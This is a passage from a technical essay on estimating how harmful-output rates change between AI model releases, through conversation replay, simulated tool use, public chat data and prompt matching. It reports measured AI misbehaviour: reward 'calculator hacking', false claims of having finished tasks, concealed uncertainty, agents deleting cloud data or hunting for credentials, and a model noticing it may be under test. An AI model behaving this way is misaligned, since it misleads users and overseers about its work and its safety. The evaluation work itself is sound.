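The corrected p-value for the comparison with the benchmarks is still below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The comparison also puts the benchmarks at a slight disadvantage, because OpenAI never designed them to predict live rates. To get a forecast from them, the team fitted a curve for each category through just three earlier releases. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark for nonviolent wrongdoing, so the curve predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4.

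The registered tests covered only GPT-5.4. Nine of the 13 large changes come from earlier releases, whose live rates OpenAI could already have known when the team ran the replays. The replay predicted the correct direction for eight of those nine changes and for all four large changes for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also published an early estimate in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which implied about 47 harassing replies per 100,000. That was closer to the live rate of 63.4 than the registered forecast of 36.5 from the improved replay, though the graders may have differed.

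### Sexual content: a lower rate on the same conversations

The replay got only one large change wrong, and that change is the most useful for separating the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the live rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. The replay had predicted a fall, as had the Production Benchmarks, on which the failure rate dropped from 6.6% to 3.9%.

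Williams and colleagues publish replayed rates in pairs, and don't label the first number in each pair. It is probably the older model's rate on its own conversations. The paper's charts include such runs, and the number for GPT-5.1 matches neither its live rate nor the forecast made before its release. On that reading, three replays split the change in sexual content into two parts:

- GPT-5.1 on its own conversations: 56.2
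- GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations: 37.8
- GPT-5.2 on its own conversations: 100.3

The matched change is 37.8 − 56.2 = −18.4 per 100,000, so GPT-5.2 produced about a third less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1 when both answered the same conversations. The mix effect is 100.3 − 37.8 = +62.5. Together they give a rise of 44.1, compared with 35.7 in live use. The replay figure is 8.4 higher because the replay overstated the rate slightly for GPT-5.1 and by more for GPT-5.2.

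The three rates are consistent with samples of about 200,000 conversations each, which would mean roughly 112, 75 and 200 replies. If the first two samples are treated as independent, the fall from the first rate to the second is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other categories show how the two parts can combine:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.1 on its own | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's | GPT-5.2 on its own | Matched change | Mix effect |
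|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 56.2 | 37.8 | 100.3 | −18.4 | +62.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 14.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 | −8.6 | +20.0 |
| Self-harm | 7.3 | 1.3 | 6.2 | −6.0 | +4.9 |
| Hate | 37.9 | 27.6 | 14.3 | −10.3 | −13.3 |

Violent wrongdoing follows the same pattern as sexual content. For self-harm, the two parts nearly cancel, and for hate they reinforce each other. The matched change is negative in all nine categories that the paper breaks down this way.

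GPT-5.2 may have been safer in every category, or something about the middle run may have lowered every rate. Williams and colleagues changed their replay system in the spring of 2026 and don't say whether all the runs for earlier releases used the same version. The first and third runs can be checked against live traffic, and their rates for sexual content were within 6% and 13% of the live rates, respectively. The middle run can't be checked this way because GPT-5.2 never handled GPT-5.1's conversations in live traffic. If that run used a different version of the replay system, part of the matched change is due to the software.

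Even if all three runs are comparable, the split gives the matched change only for the old conversations. To measure it for the new ones, OpenAI would have to replay GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1's rate on them were above 100.3, GPT-5.2 would be safer on both mixes. If it were lower, GPT-5.2 would be worse on the conversations people had with it. The mix effect of +62.5 doesn't settle this, because it only compares GPT-5.2's rates on the old and new conversations.

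The mix effect also doesn't show why the conversations changed. Different people may have used ChatGPT over the Christmas holidays, or the same people may have asked for different things, perhaps because they had discovered what GPT-5.2 would write. GPT-5.2 also wrote the earlier replies in those conversations.

The replay therefore failed as a forecast, but it may well have correctly measured how the two models differ on the same conversations.

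### Two sources of forecast error

Williams and colleagues use a replay of the new release's own conversations to divide each forecast error in two:

r(new) / r(new → old) = [r(new → new) / r(new → old)] × [r(new) / r(new → new)]

The first factor on the right is the error from the change in conversations, or *prefix shift*. Its two rates use the same model and replay system and differ only in the source of the prefixes. The second factor is the error from the *test environment*, since it compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in live use and in the replay.

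For GPT-5.2 and sexual content, this gives 88.7 / 37.8 = (100.3 / 37.8) × (88.7 / 100.3), or 2.35 = 2.65 × 0.88. Prefix shift made the forecast much too low, and the test environment offset a little of that error. A forecast can be accurate by luck if the two errors cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the worst errors came mainly from the test environment, including most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues found this encouraging, because engineers can improve a test environment but can't replay conversations that haven't happened yet. They suspect the environment's main fault was that it ran the model through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

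The figures for GPT-5.2 are less encouraging. If the unlabelled rates are what they seem to be, prefix shift alone accounts for a factor of 2.65 for sexual content and 4.2 for violent wrongdoing, while replays of GPT-5.2's own conversations came close to the live rates in both categories. Better software would therefore not have fixed these two forecasts, and prefix shift may have been unusually small for GPT-5.4.

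Prefix shift doesn't bias a matched change, because both releases answer the same prefixes. But errors in the test environment may bias it, unless they affect both releases equally.

### Simulating the tools

The test environment is hardest to reproduce when a model can take actions as well as write text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, those files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

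Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 recorded coding tasks that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 and replayed them through GPT-5.5, using another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator had access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of real tool responses. It also had read-only access to live services.

To test realism, a judge model compared the real and simulated versions of a task and picked the one it thought was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong in 11.6% of cases when the simulator lacked the extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. The second result is good evidence of realism, but it comes from only one judge and doesn't guarantee that the misbehaviour rates are right. A replay of GPT-5.4's own tasks checked those rates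 more directly and found them similar to the rates in real use.

### Comparing one replay with another

OpenAI's earlier forecasts compared a replay with live traffic, but by July 2026 its card for GPT-5.6 compared a replay through GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay through GPT-5.5. If the test environment doubles the rate for both models, the ratio of their rates is still correct. The result is therefore a matched change on GPT-5.5's conversations.

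In the card, OpenAI predicts about the same amount of disallowed content on average from the two models. Besides the small rise in sexual content, the only change that passed OpenAI's lenient significance test was a roughly 40% fall in harmful replies about mental health. On dishonesty, OpenAI found about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task and 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty.

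OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with live traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty. Even a perfect simulation would differ somewhat from live traffic by chance. If each sample contains ten cases, the card's formula implies that the gap would exceed a factor of about 2.1 one time in ten. The errors for disallowed content were mostly within the range expected from chance, but several for dishonesty were not.

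The comparison still depends on the environment affecting both models equally. If a new model uses the browser more often than the old one, for example, an unrealistic browser will distort its results more. OpenAI had also changed the replay system so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts against live rates. A developer that keeps improving its simulator needs to rerun the old model each time, just as it does when the grader changes.

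For the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
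| Tasks at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Both models were given the same tasks, so McNemar's test applies, although the card doesn't report how many tasks had only one model misbehaving. If the models never misbehaved on the same task, they differed on 107 tasks, split 73 to 34, and the p-value is below 0.001. Any overlap would reduce both counts equally and make the p-value smaller. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test.

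At least one category moved in the opposite direction from the total, since the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. The result also applies to work by OpenAI's staff, which may differ a lot from what customers do. The card's main section on disallowed content reports Astra's results on difficult conversations but gives no replay-based forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use.

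### Which weeks to replay

Usage changes from week to week, so the old release's conversations do not form a single target mix. Williams and colleagues tracked the live rates of each kind of misbehaviour while the same model was in service. In the typical category, these rates varied more within one release's time in service than between neighbouring releases. The difference between releases was larger only in the categories with the most variation.

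Some of the variation may come from OpenAI updating a system prompt without releasing a new model, which would count as a change of release under the definition used here. The rest presumably comes from users. Either way, someone who compares a week of live traffic before a release with a week after it could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, more than three months for GPT-5. They now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. A longer period includes more kinds of conversation and evens out seasonal differences, but a shorter, more recent one is closer to the conversations the new model will receive. Either period works for measuring a matched change, as long as both releases answer the same sample and the developer publishes the dates.

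### What a random sample misses

A random sample of conversations contains few cases of any rare harm. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, and that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a sample of a million. For something like help with a biological weapon, one case in ten million might still be far too many, so tests with deliberately dangerous prompts remain necessary.

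Developers could sample more heavily from conversations where harm is likely and then reweight the results, as with the prompts that the old release failed. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. This sampling would not help with harms that arise only from a new feature, such as the ability to make payments, because no one used that feature in the old conversations.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in its sample of 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new above that rate. But the only evidence for the team's assumption is that the audit would have caught one behaviour, calculator hacking, before the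 release of GPT-5.1. That behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the test.

### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

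Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the resulting estimates with live rates in 19 categories. The correlation between the estimates and the live rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. Nineteen out of twenty estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, which is close enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but not to detect most changes between releases.

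Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent ChatGPT conversations as sources for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the recent conversations. The WildChat estimates were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models had the lower live rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying past conversations works worst for agent behaviour. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to using tools and completing long tasks as in the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 revealed calculator hacking at close to its live rate, although no model in the original conversations had done it.

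Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's data. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The agreement is surprising because Petri concentrates on serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings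 may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different grader reversed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but that grader was also from OpenAI.

WildChat can give a valid matched change even though it forecasts live rates poorly. If an outsider has two releases answer the same 100,000 conversations, the answers form exact pairs, and the difference in harmful-output rates correctly describes how the releases compare on what volunteers asked in 2023 and 2024. How well it describes current use depends on how much the change varies between kinds of conversation. The developer may have trained the newer release on WildChat, since the collection is public. An outsider using the API may also not get the system prompt that ChatGPT's users get. The comparison is possible only while the developer still offers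 the old release.

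## Matching different prompts when the old release cannot be rerun

Companies regularly withdraw old releases. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, so outsiders can no longer repeat its comparison of the two through its services. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, then GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January. Requests to a retired model fail, so researchers have only the old prompts, the old release's replies and perhaps a grader's labels.

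Retirement isn't always final. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Other companies that host a model may keep it for longer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it. But a host may add its own safety filter, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models on Azure, and the filtered version is then a different release.

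### Models that change under the same name

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall call an update *silent* if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. The provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt, a safety filter or the rules for sending requests to different models. None of the nine developers they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. Only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

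Disclosed changes make it just as hard to rerun the old version. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months. OpenAI introduced the name chat-latest in May 2026 and updated the model behind it in June, August and October, according to its *Changelog*. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Customers can no longer query the version that produced any replies about images during those three days.

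*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 model services. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words in the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, where these probabilities shifted far more than usual. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights are public, and none were in OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody has confirmed them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

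This test costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs the probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts for which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter how often the model gives each answer. Whichever test researchers use, they should split the archive at each detected change and treat the parts as separate releases.

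### What an archive can still show

If the archive contains the full prompts, a researcher can run the new release on them and have the same grader label both the saved and new replies. Because each pair of replies answers the same prompt, the researcher can measure how the harmful-output rate changed on the old prompt mix without approximate matching.

A researcher can't read μ(0∣1), the old release's rate on the new prompts, directly from the archive. Estimating it requires finding old prompts that resemble the new ones, just as Ramsahai finds old policies that resemble new ones. An *approximate match* is a pair of different prompts, one answered by each release, that are alike on chosen characteristics. Approximate matching is also the only option if neither release can be run any longer, or if privacy rules limit the researcher to a description of each prompt and a label for the reply.

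### Which characteristics to record

As with Ramsahai's policies, the characteristics that matter are those that changed between the two sets and affect the outcome, which here is a harmful reply. These are plausible candidates:

| Characteristic | Example values | Type of match |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Fraud, self-harm, weapons | Exact |
| Apparent intent | Harmless, unclear, malicious | Exact |
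| Language | English, Arabic, Hindi | Exact |
| Attack style | None, role play, coded text | Exact |
| User type | Free, paying, business | Exact |
| Length | Number of words | Approximate |
| Turn number | First message, fifth message | Approximate |

Requiring exact matches on all of the first five would often be too strict. Anthropic's September 2026 test covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. With three levels of intent and five attack styles, that makes 1,680 combinations before counting user types, so a set of 1,000 prompts would leave at least 680 of them empty. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences matter least.

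The characteristics used for matching must not come from the response, because the comparison is meant to measure the response. Suppose each release gets 100 dangerous requests. The old release refuses 50 and gives harmful replies to 40 of the other 50. The new one refuses 90 and gives harmful replies to 8 of the other 10. The harmful-output rate falls from 40% to 8%. But if a researcher matches refusals with refusals and answers with answers, both releases have a rate of 0% among refusals and 80% among answers. The matched change is zero because the new release improved by refusing more often, and matching on refusal removes that improvement.

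The same mistake can be harder to spot when people label a prompt's intent. Someone who has read a harmful reply may be more likely to call the prompt malicious, so labellers should see only the prompt. Matching on turn number is also a problem, because the release affects how long a conversation lasts. If the new release refuses more firmly, many users may give up early, and those who send a fifth message will be unusually persistent. Comparing fifth messages could then make the new release look worse because its remaining users tried harder.

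One solution is to match conversations on the user's opening message, which neither release influenced, and grade each conversation as a whole. Another is to compare only replies to opening messages, but this misses harms that take several turns to develop.

### Matching on the wording

Labels such as "fraud" and "role play" leave out much of what a prompt asks for. Researchers can also compare the text itself, but they first have to turn it into numbers. They might count how often each word occurs, estimate how much of the text concerns each of several topics, or use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two such lists, u and v, is the cosine distance:

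distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the lists are proportional. If the lists are word counts, the distance is 1 for two texts with no words in common. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of the field, calls exact matching ideal but nearly impossible with text.

Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen developed a method for this in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020). In one application, they studied how censorship affects social media users in China. They matched users who had a post censored with users who had similar histories and had written similar posts that weren't censored. The censored users were more likely to be censored again, but they didn't post less.

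The method matches texts on their topics and on a propensity score, which measures how strongly a text's words predict censorship. Matching on the score alone could pair a post about protests with a pornographic one, because censors were equally likely to remove both, while matching on topics alone could pair a post about a protest march with one about a holiday parade. Both problems can also occur with prompts. A request for hate speech and a question about overdoses could have the same propensity score because both became more common by the same factor. Two requests about medicines could have the same topic even though only one contains a jailbreak phrase that began to circulate after the old release was withdrawn.

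To test the method, Roberts and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether articles on international relations get fewer citations when women write them. The original researchers had people read the articles and record their subjects and methods. Text matching gave a similar estimate without these records. This is encouraging for unlabelled archives, but it is only one case, and both estimates could be wrong.

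### How well text matching works

Different matching methods can choose very different matches. In *Matching with Text Data* (2018), Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues tried 130 methods, each combining a text representation with a distance measure, on 3,361 articles from Fox News and CNN. Thirteen found no matches. The other 117 together found 30,647 different pairs, but more than three quarters of these pairs were each found by only one method.

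The researchers then asked people to rate a sample of 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (covering the same event). They combined the ratings with a statistical model to estimate the average quality of each method's matches:

| Method | Pairs found | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ten topics, each divided into two levels | 1,605 | 1.4 |
| Thirty topics, each divided into three levels | 50 | 5.7 |
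| Weighted word counts with cosine distance | 582 | 7.1 |

Matching on topics divided into levels gave either many poor matches or a few better ones. Matching on word counts gave many good matches, and they were better than those from embeddings. But the embeddings were an early kind, made by averaging the vectors of individual words, so current ones may do better.

Word counts suit news stories, where a name or a flight number can identify the event, but they could work badly for prompts. "How do I kill a python?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their words, while the same request in English and Arabic may share none. A jailbreak can also hide a short request inside a long story, so two prompts with the same story will look almost identical even if one asks for a poem and the other for a bomb recipe. To address this, a researcher could match the request and the story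 separately.

Mozer and colleagues advise researchers to run their own checks, since the best method may differ between collections. Roberts and colleagues also recommend reading matched texts side by side. For prompts, readers should judge, without seeing the replies, whether the two requests are about equally likely to lead to harm rather than whether they concern the same subject.

Mozer and colleagues also show how to compare more than two groups. They took 9,905 articles from 13 news outlets, chose 150 that represented the whole collection, and found 150 similar articles from each outlet. Before matching, an outlet could seem to favour a party because of which stories it covered or how it covered them. Matching removed most of the effect of story choice. Most of the differences between outlets in how they treated the parties remained, although outlets such as Breitbart and Fox News appeared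 more favourable to Democrats and less favourable to Republicans than before matching. A researcher with archives from several releases could choose one set of prompts as the target mix and match every archive to it.

### A test with a new type of prompt

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 prompts of types A and B that the old release answered. The new release has answered a different set of 1,000, which also includes a new type, C:

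| Type | Old release: harmful / prompts | New release: harmful / prompts | Propensity score, e | Weight, e / (1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 600 (1%) | 1 / 200 (0.5%) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B | 40 / 400 (10%) | 48 / 600 (8%) | 3/5 | 3/2 |
| C | None | 20 / 200 (10%) | 1 | Undefined |
| Total | 46 / 1,000 (4.6%) | 69 / 1,000 (6.9%) | | |

The raw rate rises by 2.3 points, although the new release does better on both A and B. Of the 800 type A prompts, 200 are new, so their propensity score is 1/4. The weights make the 600 old A prompts count as 200 and the 400 old B prompts count as 600, which is the mix of A and B in the new set. The two releases' rates on that mix are:

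- Old release: (6 × 1/3 + 40 × 3/2) / 800 = 62 / 800 = 7.75%
- New release: (1 + 48) / 800 = 6.125%

The matched change is therefore −1.625 points, but it covers only the 80% of the new set that has counterparts in the old one. The old set has no type C prompts, so weighting cannot correct this failure of overlap.

The old mix doesn't have this problem, since the new set contains both of its types. On that mix, the new release's rate would be 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.5%, a matched change of −1.1 points. This figure doesn't cover type C.

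Describing prompts in more detail makes it more likely that some will have no counterpart in the other set. For example, type B might include attacks in several languages, some of which appear only in the new set. A researcher who ignores language will find a counterpart for every B prompt, but some matches will be poor because the languages differ. With detailed embeddings, almost every prompt is unique, so whether it has a counterpart depends on how much difference the researcher accepts.

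### Bounds on the full change

Let r be the old release's unknown harmful-output rate on type C, in per cent. On the full new set, its rate would have been 6.2 + 0.2r, since the 62 harmful outputs from A and B are 6.2% of 1,000 and C makes up a fifth of the set. The new release's rate is 6.9%, so:

full change = 0.7 − 0.2r points

The rate r must be between 0% and 100%, so the full change is between −19.3 points, if the old release always failed on C, and +0.7 points, if it never did. These results therefore don't show whether the new release is better on the new set. It is better if r is above 3.5% and worse if r is below that.

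The range is 20 points wide because C makes up 20% of the new set. If C made up 2% of the target mix, the range would be two points wide. Collecting more A and B prompts wouldn't narrow the range.

A mostly negative range doesn't make an improvement likely, because harmful-output rates tend to be close to zero. A researcher can narrow the range with assumptions. If C was no easier than A and no harder than B for the old release, r is between 1% and 10%, and the full change is between +0.5 and −1.3 points. If the old release was at least as likely to fail on C as the new one, the full rate fell by at least 1.3 points. Each assumption needs a reason, such as results from a similar model.

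Sometimes the upper bound is the right answer. Suppose the new release can make payments, the old one couldn't, and type C consists of attempts to misuse this ability. The old release would have caused no harm of this kind, so r is 0 and the full change is +0.7 points. Users of the new release do face a harm that they didn't face before, although a developer might object that counting it penalises the release for being more useful.

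### Dropping the unmatched prompts

The simplest way to deal with type C is to leave it out and report −1.6 points. As with insurance policies, this changes the mix that the estimate describes, so Roberts and colleagues say that researchers should describe the group to which the estimate still applies. The omission is serious here because the dropped prompts account for 20 of the new release's 69 harmful outputs.

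A type with only a few old prompts can be a bigger problem than one with none. Suppose the archive had contained two C prompts. The score for C would be 200/202, and each of the two would get a weight of 100. Changing the label on one reply would then move the estimate of the old release's rate on the full new set by ten percentage points. The estimate would be 6.2% if neither reply was harmful, 16.2% if one was and 26.2% if both were.

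Analysts often avoid such weights by *trimming*, or dropping items whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. Dropping every type with a score above 0.9 would remove C and make the estimate more stable. But the cut-off affects which change the analyst measures. A cut-off of 0.5 would also remove B, and the estimate would then be the change for A alone, −0.5 points. The analyst should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and list the types that were removed.

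It's usually better to report C separately than to drop it without saying so. The developer could say that the rate fell from 7.75% to 6.1% on the 80% of new prompts with counterparts, and that the new release failed on 10% of the rest, which have no comparison. A reader who cares most about type C then learns how often the new release fails on it, and can use the bounds to see how much the missing comparison matters.

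WildChat has this gap for long tasks that use tools, and weighting can't supply the missing conversations. Sheahan and Carroll argue for new public collections of long conversations with tool use, shared with users' consent. Companies could check these collections against their private data.

### Extrapolating to the new type

A regression can predict r from the old release's results on A and B. Suppose that every A prompt is the first message in a conversation, every B prompt the third and every C prompt the fifth. The old release's rate rose from 1% on first messages to 10% on third messages. If the rate kept rising in a straight line, it would be 19% on fifth messages. A logistic regression instead multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by the same factor at each step. The odds rose from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, so the next step would take them to 11/9, or a rate of 55%.

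| Assumption about the old release on type C | Rate on C | Full change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 0% | +0.7 |
| Same as on A | 1% | +0.5 |
| Same as on B | 10% | −1.3 |
| Straight line | 19% | −3.1 |
| Logistic curve | 55% | −10.3 |
| Always harmful | 100% | −19.3 |

The straight line and the logistic curve both fit the old results perfectly, but they give changes of −3.1 and −10.3 points. No amount of data on first and third messages would show which is right for the fifth. Extrapolation is safer over a short distance. If C prompts were fourth messages, the two predictions would be 14.5% and about 27%.

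A regression can also extrapolate without the analyst noticing. Suppose the analyst fits one effect for each prompt type and one for the release. Least squares gives a release effect of −1.42 points, a weighted average of the changes for A and B. The regression applies the same change to C, although the old data contain no C prompts. The new C prompts affect only the estimate for type C, and the output contains no warning, so the analyst could easily report −1.42 points as the change for all 1,000 new prompts.

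### Matching, weighting and regression compared

The methods give different answers in the example mainly because they apply to different prompts:

| Method | Matched change (points) | Prompts to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with replacement | −1.63 on average | The 800 new A and B prompts |
| Weighting by e / (1 − e) | −1.63 | The 800 new A and B prompts |
| Matching without replacement | −1.50 on average | 200 new A and 400 new B prompts |
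| Weighting by 1/e and 1/(1 − e) | −1.33 | A and B prompts from both sets |
| Regression with one release effect | −1.42 | All prompts, by assumption |

Matching without replacement leaves out 200 of the new B prompts, because only 400 old ones are available. Full matching avoids this by letting several prompts share a match. *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in observational data* (2022), a medical paper, describes full matching as particularly effective at reducing bias.

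Ramsahai mentions *inverse probability weighting* as an alternative to matching. Its standard form weights new prompts by 1/e and old ones by 1/(1 − e). This makes both sets resemble the mix of old and new prompts combined, which is rarely the mix of interest.

With only two types to match, weighting is better than matching because it uses every old prompt and doesn't choose partners at random. With many characteristics, the analyst has to estimate the propensity score, and errors in it can produce some very large weights. Matching allows a caliper, a limit on how much paired prompts can differ, on individual characteristics. Matched pairs, unlike weights, can also be checked by reading them. If a reader finds a request for malware paired with a homework question, the analyst can tighten the match.

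Regression makes good use of small samples if its formula is right, but rare harms make the formula hard to check. The archive in the example contains only 46 harmful outputs, too few to reliably estimate the effects of dozens of topics, languages and attack styles. The propensity score is easier to estimate because it predicts which set a prompt came from, and each set has about a thousand examples. An analyst can also run a regression on the matched sample, as with insurance policies.

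### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimate combines weights with predictions and needs only one of them to be right. Let m(x) be the predicted probability that the old release gives a harmful reply to a prompt with characteristics x, and let w(x) be the weight e / (1 − e). With n new prompts that have counterparts, the estimate of the old release's rate on them is:

[Σ m(x) over new prompts + Σ w(x) × (y − m(x)) over old prompts] / n

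The first sum is the number of harmful replies that the regression predicts. The second corrects it using the regression's errors on the old prompts, with those prompts weighted to resemble the new ones.

Suppose the regression is bad and predicts 4.6% for every prompt. It then predicts 36.8 harmful replies on the 800 new A and B prompts. On the old prompts, it predicts 27.6 for A, where there were 6, and 18.4 for B, where there were 40. The correction is −21.6 × 1/3 + 21.6 × 3/2 = 25.2. Adding this to 36.8 gives 62, and 62 / 800 is the correct 7.75%.

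If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors on each type add up to zero, so there is nothing for the bad weights to distort. If both are wrong, the protection disappears:

| | Correct weights | Equal weights for all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for each type | 7.75% | 7.75% |
| 4.6% predicted for every prompt | 7.75% | 4.6% |

With the last figure, the new release's 6.125% would look like a rise of about 1.5 points instead of a fall of 1.6.

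Antonelli, Cefalu and colleagues apply the same idea to matching in *Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment* (2016). They match on both the propensity score and a *prognostic score*, which predicts the outcome, and show that the estimate approaches the right answer as the sample grows if the model for either score is correct. They designed the method for data with many characteristics and few cases, and used it on insurance claims to study how gender affects opioid prescriptions. For prompts, the prognostic score would be the predicted chance of a harmful reply from the old release. Matching on it as well would help avoid pairing a dangerous request with a harmless one that has the same propensity score.

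Double robustness offers less protection than its name suggests, because both models usually rely on the same recorded characteristics. If the archive doesn't record attack style, both may be wrong for the same reason. Double robustness also doesn't solve the problem of type C, because the correction needs old prompts of that type. Without them, the estimate for C depends entirely on the regression's extrapolation.

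### Using the notice period

Researchers can prevent some of these gaps before a model retires. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones, and advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement before switching. For later comparisons, researchers should ideally also include unusual requests, such as attacks in rare languages or long conversations with tools, because types that are rare now may be common in the next test. Outsiders should check the terms of service first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it.

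Saving several replies to each prompt would also help, because a single reply will usually miss a failure that occurs one time in ten. Researchers can do this for GPT-5 until 11 December.

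## When a matched difference is not a change in the model

Suppose two releases have answered the same prompts, or prompts that a researcher has carefully matched, and the new release has a lower harmful-output rate. The obvious conclusion is that the model became safer, but it depends on four assumptions:

- The developer measured harm in the same way for both releases.
- The two sets of prompts don't differ in some unrecorded way that affects harm.
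- The releases didn't influence which prompts they received.
- The models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use.

Exact pairs rule out unrecorded differences between prompts but don't solve the other three problems. Even if all four assumptions hold, the comparison only shows that the release changed. A new system prompt could have caused the difference without any change to the model's weights.

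### Changes in tests and graders

Google DeepMind publishes safety results for its Gemini models as differences from an earlier model, without giving the rates themselves. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported that the model's score for multilingual safety, where lower is better, was 5.45 points below Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported that the model's score was 5.4 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash's. We can't conclude from these two differences that the second change cancelled the first, because neither compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

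But Google says in both cards that it has improved its tests and that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. This applies to differences between rates as well as to the rates themselves. If the September test were strict enough to double every model's rate, July's fall would have been 10.9 points on the September scale, and the two changes would no longer cancel out. The change from Gemini 3.6 to 3.7 is also missing.

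Comparing two models within one card is safer, provided that Google ran both on the new test. Even then, the grader may make more mistakes on one model than on the other. The rate that a grader reports is:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

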